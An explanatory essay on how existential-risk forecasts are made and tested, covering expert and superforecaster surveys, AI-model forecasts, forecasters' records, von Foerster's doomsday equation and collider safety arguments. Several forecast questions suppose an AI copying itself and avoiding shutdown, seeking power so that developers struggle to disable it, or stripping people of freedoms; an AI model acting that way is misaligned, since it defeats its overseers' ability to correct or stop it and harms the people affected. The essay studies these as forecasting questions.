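| June–October 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters among them | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
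| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered this version | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" caused by AI | None | 5% |
| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts on LEAP | Global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2050 and by 2100 | 2% and 5% |
| September 2026 | Four AI models in AIRO | Global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2050 and by 2100 | 6% and 12.3% |
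| November 2026 | 241 language models | The same as for the AI researchers | None | 10% |

The AI researchers and the LEAP experts both gave a median of 5%, but for different outcomes. The LEAP question was about the death of more than 10% of humanity, so a disaster that killed a billion people and left seven billion alive would count. The researchers' question excluded such a disaster but included a permanent loss of control in which nobody died. The tournament also defined "extinction" loosely, as a fall in the population below 5,000.

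Even professional forecasters mix up such outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which announced AIRO, misreports Amodei's 25% estimate as a probability of human extinction within the next few decades.

### Why months of debate changed few minds

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month process with four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, and later argued their case to members of the other group. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

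Money is a poor incentive for forecasts about extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, and repeats a warning that this is probably too low, since users risk nothing by predicting survival. The tournament's organisers tried to get round the problem by also paying participants to predict one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of extinction, but that may only be because people who hold a widely held opinion find it easier to guess what others think.

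The experts and superforecasters ended about as far apart as they began, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially moved the other. Participants who commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* partly blamed the format. Teams of about a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames, debated in written comment threads. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by then having forgotten the details. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

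The format can't be the whole explanation, because the most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly well about 45 shorter-range questions. People who expect similar events over the next few years disagree mainly about what happens afterwards, which no one can check yet. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered disease. This suggests that part of the disagreement comes from a general sense of how fragile the world is, which an argument about AI would not change.

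Estimates varied enormously within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction by AI was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Seven people in the tournament answered exactly zero. Some of them may have thought extinction by AI impossible, while others may have meant something like one in a billion and rounded down. The difference matters because, under Bayes' rule, no evidence could raise the estimate of someone who literally meant zero. A few zeros hardly affect a median, but a single zero reduces a geometric mean, another common way of combining forecasts, to zero.

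### Twenty-two people who tried harder

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about it. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

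| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms human minds in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

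The concerned group's final estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics', and many of the people who had changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so ignorance of it was not the main obstacle to agreement. But one reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the claim that opened the group's own summary, which was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

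Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but they disagreed about how long it would take to far surpass people, how often it would develop deadly goals, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

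Another reader argued that a long argument's failure to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the argument is flawed. That failure is some evidence against it, because most long arguments about the future turn out to be mistaken. But the sceptics' case also failed to persuade the specialists, and the superforecasters had earned their records on very different questions.

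The participants looked for a crux, a question whose answer would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if a group found this, and the concerned participants would worry less if none did. But they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds.

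The two groups' answers were much closer on the thousand-year question. That question covers large falls in population and very low wellbeing as well as extinction, so similar answers don't show that the groups agreed about extinction. The sceptics' answers do suggest that they were not especially optimistic about AI in the long run. They mostly thought any disaster would come later than the concerned group expected.

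### Events that would change minds

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically for informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each how likely AI was to reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They then asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially, and for further events that would change it again if the first ones happened. The answers form a branching diagram, the "conditional tree" of the title. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own probability of the population collapse.

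A useful question asks about an event that is reasonably likely and would substantially change your estimate of the risk. Suppose you give extinction a 1% chance. An event with a one in 10,000 chance might raise that to 50%, but asking about it would move your estimate by only about 0.01 percentage points on average. An event with a 20% chance that would raise the estimate to 3% is much more useful. If it didn't happen, your estimate would fall to 0.5%, so the average movement would be 0.8 points. McCaslin and colleagues used a more elaborate measure based on the same idea, in which a question scoring 100% would be as informative as learning whether the extinction happens.

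| Event | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale by 2050 and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems somewhere deprive many people of their assets, votes, movement or similar freedoms | 3.55% |
| A question about revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| By 2050, developers have to spend over $5 million trying to disable an AI that has sought power | 1.59% |
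| Making a pathogen that could cause extinction becomes feasible | 1.37% |
| The best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites, on aligning superintelligence | 0.28% |

The new questions were much more informative than the popular ones, nine times as informative on average for those about events up to 2030. But even the best question scored only about 6%, and it was about a disaster that would kill many people. Evidence that would persuade these superforecasters may therefore come only after something terrible has happened.

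The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts also cared about whether anyone had succeeded in aligning advanced AI. This partly explains why the two groups can watch the same year of AI progress without moving closer to agreement. The evidence for a real difference is weak, though, because most questions had only eight raters. Every expert was also worried and every superforecaster sceptical, so it is unclear whether they valued different evidence because of their training or their existing beliefs.

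### Who answers

A survey of people who chose to take part can mislead even if everyone answers honestly. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. If everyone else would have answered below 1%, the true median estimate of the risk would be below 1% instead of 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that the bias is nearly that large. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced that result by themselves.

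Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. AI Impacts replies that it had little reason to please its funders because it had no trouble finding money, and that it spent much of the money on paying researchers to respond. The movement's influence is easier to see in the 2022 tournament, where about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended one of its meetups. Part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore be a gap between people inside and outside the movement.

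The 59 safety leaders are the most heavily selected group in the first table, because people who think the danger is tiny seldom spend their careers on it. Their answers still ranged from 5% to 95%, and one respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely. Their median of 25% fairly summarizes the views of one part of the field, but not those of AI experts in general.

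*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about them. Both are probably true, and a survey taken at one time can't show how much each contributes.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event where Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Kestin put objections to him. The median risk estimate among the 89 people who answered both times rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Among the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs. An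 hour with one persuasive speaker changed newcomers' estimates more than four months of debate changed those of the tournament's participants. But the respondents had chosen to attend, and they had just heard far more from one side than the other.

### How wording changes the answer

During the tournament project, the institute also asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages. It was 1 in 30 million, about 1.5 million times lower, when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Percentages may encourage people to pick a number between 1 and 99, while examples about lotteries and lightning may encourage them to pick a tiny one, so neither answer clearly shows what the public believes.

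One reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* asked whether the experts' high estimates for AI could have the same cause. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for experts, most of whom had settled views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the public's answers changed so much that even a far weaker effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered the experts' 3% estimate by a factor of only 100, it would become 0.03%.

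The AI researchers' answers were steadier. AI Impacts asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four slightly different ways, and the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. All four asked for percentages, so they don't show whether asking for odds would have changed the answers. A writer can also make the field sound calm or alarmed by choosing among accurate statistics. For the version in the first table, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8% to 51.4% of researchers in the same survey gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question.

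Polls that use words instead of numbers are even harder to interpret. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", but one person may call a 1% chance moderate and another 30%. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause the end of the human race. In another survey that year, 66% thought extinction by AI within ten years "not at all likely". The same person could give both answers, since only the second question set a time limit.

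### Forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from AI models every week. It uses the four models that score highest on an index of AI capability, with at most one from each model family. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits a probability with its reasons. AI models can answer thousands of questions without fatigue, and by July 2026 one had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill.

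The models' median forecast in September was a 0.47% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by the end of 2030, compared with 0.3% from the LEAP experts. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Each model's forecast for 2030 was about 1.4 times as high under the assumption that AI would improve faster over the next six months than the model had forecast.

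Kauk's 241 models agreed with one another much more closely than people do. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the AI researchers. This agreement counts for less because the models learned from much of the same text, including reports of expert surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. In the extreme case, 241 answers would be no more informative than one. Kauk warns that the models may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

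He did find that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher probabilities. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. More capable models may estimate the danger more accurately, or their answers may reflect more of what worried people have written. Giving models more time to reason hardly changed their best estimate, but it widened the range they gave around it, mostly by raising the upper end.

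AIRO deserves more attention because its models do fresh research and people can check their shorter-range forecasts. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points to two weaknesses directly relevant to extinction. AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is if AI improves quickly, when the institute tested them about a year earlier. They have also tended to underestimate AI, as human forecasters do. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but OpenAI's agents solved one in September.

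### The forecasters' records

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
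| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Language models improved faster than expected, which affected all four results, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four. If the results had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 500 for the whole set, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000.

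The experts were less wrong about AI because they expected faster change, but the same expectation made them less accurate on other questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts, who expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, which is a reason to give a group's median more weight than a typical member's forecast.

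Most people kept underestimating AI progress after the tournament. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be too slow, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open problem like those of the Millennium Prize until about 2054. Todd gave only a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. He also forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but it reached 94% by September.

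He identifies two mistakes in his forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he assumed a pace between the old and the new. He also misjudged how test scores relate to progress. A rise from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark may represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

Some forecasts were close or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Two other forecasts were fairly close, though the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected somewhat faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Most people were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or the size of the economy.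 The forecasters' clearest weakness has been judging what AI can do. They have been better at judging how quickly it changes the world, and that pace has been closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

### Whether accuracy carries over to extinction

The tournament's most accurate participants did not agree about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. One reader of the results pointed out that a few forecasters with outstanding records, including the group Samotsvety, think AI is more dangerous than the average superforecaster does. These are only a handful of cases, and the reader admitted to noticing them partly because they shared the reader's view.

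Correcting a forecaster's mistakes about the speed of AI progress may barely change their extinction estimate. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance to very capable AI by 2100. If they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their extinction estimate would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. Their estimate is low mainly because of what they expect to happen after such AI arrives, which benchmark scores do not measure.

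But faster progress could also make those later steps more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what the LEAP experts expect in two cases, a slow one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
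|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

By 2100 the risk is five times as high in the rapid case. As a rough illustration, multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by five gives 1.9%, compared with the AI experts' 3%. Correcting for the speed of AI could therefore close much of the gap between those two medians, though LEAP's factor comes from a different group forecasting a different outcome. The factor may also exaggerate the effect of speed. Alexander explains that a conditional forecast doesn't isolate a cause, because other things may tend to accompany the condition. Rapid progress is more likely in a world where companies are racing and governments leave them alone, and both would be dangerous in their own right.

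The superforecasters earned their title on questions that usually covered less than two years. Some of the tournament's questions about 2030 will test their forecasting over a longer period. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have been much closer about the arrival of such AI, but they could still be wrong about whether it kills people.

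LEAP's forecasts of smaller disasters are a better test of whether superforecasters are complacent about AI. Its superforecasters give a 70% chance that by 2050 a single event caused by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. They expect accidents at least as much as the experts do, so they are not simply complacent. LEAP also asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and both superforecasters and experts gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The outcome will show which group is better at predicting how governments respond to danger, and those responses affect the chance that a serious failure grows into a catastrophe.

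## How claims of certain doom and certain safety are tested

A physicist and an ecologist each predicted that humanity would end by November 2026, though only the ecologist really believed it.

### The population equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article in the journal *Science*, calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They began with the usual equation for a growing population, in which N is the number of people, t is time and a is the growth rate:

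dN/dt = aN

If a is constant, the population doubles at regular intervals but never becomes infinite. Biologists often assume that a falls as a population gets more crowded, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed the opposite about people. Since people can communicate and cooperate, they reasoned, a larger population can produce better technology and living conditions, so a should rise with N. They wrote the growth rate as a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants. The solution is

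N = K / (t₀ − t)ᵏ

where K is another constant. At the date t₀, the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and N becomes infinite. They called that date "doomsday".

They found the constants by fitting the formula to 24 estimates of the world's population over nearly two thousand years. The best fit had K at 179 billion, k at 0.99 and t₀ at 2026.87, and the estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because k is close to 1, the population given by the formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀, so it doubles every time the remaining time halves.

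| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026) that the formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993 (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists follow-up articles with titles such as "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). By 1987 the formula had 27 years of success, but more than one curve can fit the same history. *End of the world in 2026?* still gets a reasonable fit after moving doomsday to about 2100 and changing k to 1.17.

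Von Foerster wrongly assumed that growth would keep speeding up as the population grew. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth peaked in the 1960s and that the birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

*Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes a letter that a woman in Nova Scotia sent von Foerster in November 1960, weeks after he published his population equation. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation "would soon be regulated". She based this on the unwanted pregnancies she knew of, including her own. Her prediction proved more accurate over the next sixty years than his equation.

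Von Foerster did not mean the date seriously. It was his birthday, although the published margin of error was five and a half years either way. TIME reported in 1960 that he did not really believe the population would become infinite. The article describes only what will happen "if" growth continues as before, and it calls for a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half. Rocha, who discussed the article with von Foerster, thinks his larger point was that past trends are a poor guide to systems that can adapt (*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, 2026). But von Foerster had trained as a magician and, according to MacEachern, never broke character, so many people took the article as a plain prediction.

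The article was correct as a conditional claim. If the population had kept growing in that way, it would have become infinite, which is impossible, so the growth had to stop. The equation could not show when or how it would stop, and it gave no reason to expect anyone to be crushed.

### McPherson's ten years

On 24 November 2016, Guy McPherson, a retired professor of ecology at the University of Arizona, told the New Zealand broadcaster Paul Henry, "I can't imagine there will be a human on the planet in ten years." He added that "we don't have ten years" and called extinction "locked in" (transcript, McPherson 2016, *Born in Captivity*).

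His predicted dates for human extinction had been getting closer. Pacific Media Watch reported that on an earlier tour he gave humanity up to 40 years. In 2015, Eugene Weekly's *Radical Predictions* reported that he gave it 10 to 20 years at best. Newshub (2018) reported that he still predicted 2026 and suggested that extinction might come even sooner.

McPherson based his argument on feedbacks, in which warming causes further warming. Melting ice exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight, and thawing ground releases methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. He thought specialists each studied one feedback and almost nobody added them up. He expected that as temperatures rose, crops would fail, societies would collapse, and the world's 443 nuclear power plants would melt down for lack of cooling water.

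The climate scientist James Renwick went to one of Guy McPherson's talks and checked the calculations. In *Guy McPherson and the end of humanity (not)*, Renwick traces much of the scientific case to a pseudonymous blog post that predicted about 10°C of warming within a decade. The post used February 2016, the most unusually warm month on record, as its baseline. It added 2.5°C for the loss of industrial haze, which reflects sunlight, although the best estimate was about 0.25°C. It also added 1.6°C for the loss of Arctic ice, which Renwick thought might be right for the Arctic but not for the whole world. He found no clear sign in the geological record that 10°C of warming in ten years was possible.

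The reasoning also contained a mistake, which the science writer Scott Johnson summed up in Eugene Weekly as "positive feedbacks exist, ergo extinction". Suppose every degree of warming causes another half a degree. An initial degree then leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … degrees, which adds up to two. Warming grows without limit only if each degree causes at least one more. McPherson had counted 39 feedbacks by the time of his earlier tour, but the number of feedbacks doesn't measure their combined strength.

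McPherson said he could be wrong and admitted to "cherry picking" his evidence. He also accused climate scientists of malpractice for not telling the public about "our 99 percent certainty of death". The Georgia Straight's *Climate Cassandra Guy McPherson makes a case that scientists, IPCC, and media* quotes the climate scientist Michael Mann, who called this kind of rhetoric "extremely destructive". Since 2016 the world has warmed by a few tenths of a degree.

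### What a failed prediction proves

Shendruk collected about 280 dated predictions of doomsday, the earliest from the years 66 to 70. She doubts that the list is complete, but all the predictions on it whose dates have passed were wrong. Nobody would have survived to add a correct prediction of human extinction, so the list can't show that predictions of doom are always wrong.

The failed predictions do count against the methods behind them. Most of the people on Shendruk's list expected God to end the world, so their mistakes are weak evidence about nuclear weapons or AI. The 1960 equation is more relevant because it shows that a confident extrapolation can fit centuries of data and still go badly wrong. People could make the same mistake by extending a graph of AI progress to a date for superintelligence, or by assuming that humanity's long record of survival will continue despite new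 technology.

A better test is to look for events that should happen before the end, because some people would still be alive to record whether they did. In 2015 McPherson said that people and other species might die on a massive scale within as little as 18 months. That did not happen, nor did anything close to 10°C of warming. These failures are fair evidence against his theory, and they were visible years before 2026. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone in 2035 should be able to say what people would see by 2028.

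Survival itself is much stronger evidence against a claim of certainty than against a moderate one. Suppose you are equally unsure between a theory that gives a 99% chance of extinction within ten years and one that gives no chance. If everyone is still here after ten years, the probability of the first theory falls from 50% to about 1%. If the first theory had given only a 10% chance, its probability would fall to just 47%. So if humanity is alive and well in September 2036, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% may still have been reasonable. (Allowing for the fact that only survivors can do this calculation would make both of these falls smaller.)

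A prediction can also fail because people listened to it. Von Foerster and colleagues said that the birth rate would have to fall by about half, and it did. Their article probably contributed little to the decline, since growth began to slow at about the time it appeared and many women already wanted smaller families. Anyone who says that a warning prevented a disaster should be able to name what people did because of it, since otherwise the same claim could excuse any failed prediction.

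If humanity survives, McPherson can't say that people acted in time, because he said it was already too late for anything they did to save the species. Yudkowsky and Soares could, since they predict extinction only if someone builds superintelligence. If governments agreed to a halt and everyone lived, their claim would remain untested, though not necessarily wrong. People therefore have to judge it by the argument instead of waiting for the result.

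### How reassurance goes wrong

Claims of safety also fail, and there are usually survivors to record the failure. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in March 1954, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons because their calculation had left out lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

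Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this example to argue more generally that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, the result is the probability of the disaster if their argument is sound. They might have made a mistake, and no argument can fully allow for its own mistakes. Ord and colleagues distinguish three places to look for mistakes.

- *The theory.* Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He knew nothing of radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth, and the true age is about 4.5 billion years.
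- *The model*, which applies a theory to a particular case. The designers of Castle Bravo understood nuclear physics but left out a reaction that mattered.
- *The calculation.* NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Such mistakes are common even in published research. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones do. Some papers also contain serious mistakes but are never retracted. Another study found errors, mostly in rounding or copying, in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. So when a paper's estimate of a risk is one in a billion, a hidden mistake in the paper is much more likely than the disaster it describes.

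### Collider risk

Particle colliders are the best-known test of this point. Some people feared the collider at Brookhaven might create a speck of hypothetical "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. Physicists set upper limits on the risk partly by noting that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

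Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objects to how two teams interpreted their upper limits on the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. In the first version of their report, Busza and colleagues wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error", a phrase they removed after Kent complained. Dar and colleagues set a limit of 1 in 50 million for ten years of operation and concluded that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year periods, and if the risk were at the limit in each of them, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%.

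Kent also multiplied the limit of 1 in 50 million by the six billion people then alive, which gives 120 expected deaths. He thought nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. The leader of CERN's panel called the multiplication "absurd". But British rules on nuclear waste required a risk below one in a million a year for accidents that might kill only a few people. Kent calculated that applying the same standard to everyone on Earth would require a yearly risk below about one in a quadrillion (a million billion).

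These were upper limits on the risk, which Kent stresses could be zero. He also describes an invented figure that probably overstated the risk. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that it had come out slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

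Dar and colleagues' argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. That is more than 100,000 times the limit on risk that the argument was meant to establish for ten years of operation. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and got an even lower limit, below one in a trillion a year. The original conclusion was probably right, but people had been relying on a flawed argument for it.

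Physicists made a more careful safety case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which opened in 2008. Some people feared that it would create a black hole. Physicists argued that any such hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar holes made by cosmic rays. If that was wrong too, a hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument is needed only if the ones before it fail, so a single mistake would not ruin the case.

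Even so, an argument that a risk is small can't justify an arbitrarily low probability, because the people who made the argument may be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is less likely than winning a lottery with odds of one in ten million five times in a row. The chance that physicists have misunderstood something about black holes is small, but it is higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

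### Applying the formula to both sides

Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(A) is how likely you think the argument is to be correct, and P(X | not A) is the probability you would give X if the argument were wrong.

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report with a risk estimate of one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

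The same method works on claims of doom. Suppose someone argues that extinction is 99% likely, you give the argument a 70% chance of being sound, and you would put the risk at 10% without it:

0.99 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.3 ≈ 0.72

Now suppose someone argues that the risk is one in a million. You trust this argument more, at 95%, and would put the risk at 1% without it:

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

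Both changes are large. The first result is a 72% risk, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 28%. The second is a risk of about 1 in 2,000, roughly 500 times the stated risk. Moderate claims hardly change. A claimed risk of 20%, given the same trust and fallback as the doom argument, would become 17%.

The fallback should be whatever the remaining evidence supports, and this is usually the hardest number to choose. It should not be zero, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about what training does to an AI's goals, people might still use AI to build a biological weapon. Being unsure doesn't justify a fallback of 50% either. In the safety example, a fallback of 0.1% instead of 1% would lower the risk from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 20,000. The formula can't show which fallback is right, but it does show that the original one in a million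 is believable only if the argument is almost certainly sound or the danger would be tiny even without it.

Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. If people would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths in return for the research, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the risk of a disaster that killed everyone would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They did not think anyone had shown this, and they wanted more work done before CERN turned the machine on. CERN went ahead, and no disaster followed. This is little evidence against their view, because there would probably have been no disaster even if the risk had been 1 in 1,000.

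A second argument for safety can greatly reduce the estimated risk if it is independent of the first. Suppose two arguments each put the risk at one in a million, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. If the risk in that case is still 1%, the overall risk falls from 1 in 2,000 with one argument to about 1 in 38,000 with two. But arguments that seem separate often share assumptions. Kent points out that the limits from cosmic rays relied partly on the same physics as the theoretical case for safety. Ten essays that all depend on AI staying easy to switch off provide little more reassurance than one.

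Some critics think this reasoning could rule out even harmless acts, such as dropping a pencil, because nobody can be certain that dropping one won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way a dropped pencil could do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar worry about AI, that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone could block anything by describing a big enough disaster. It answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

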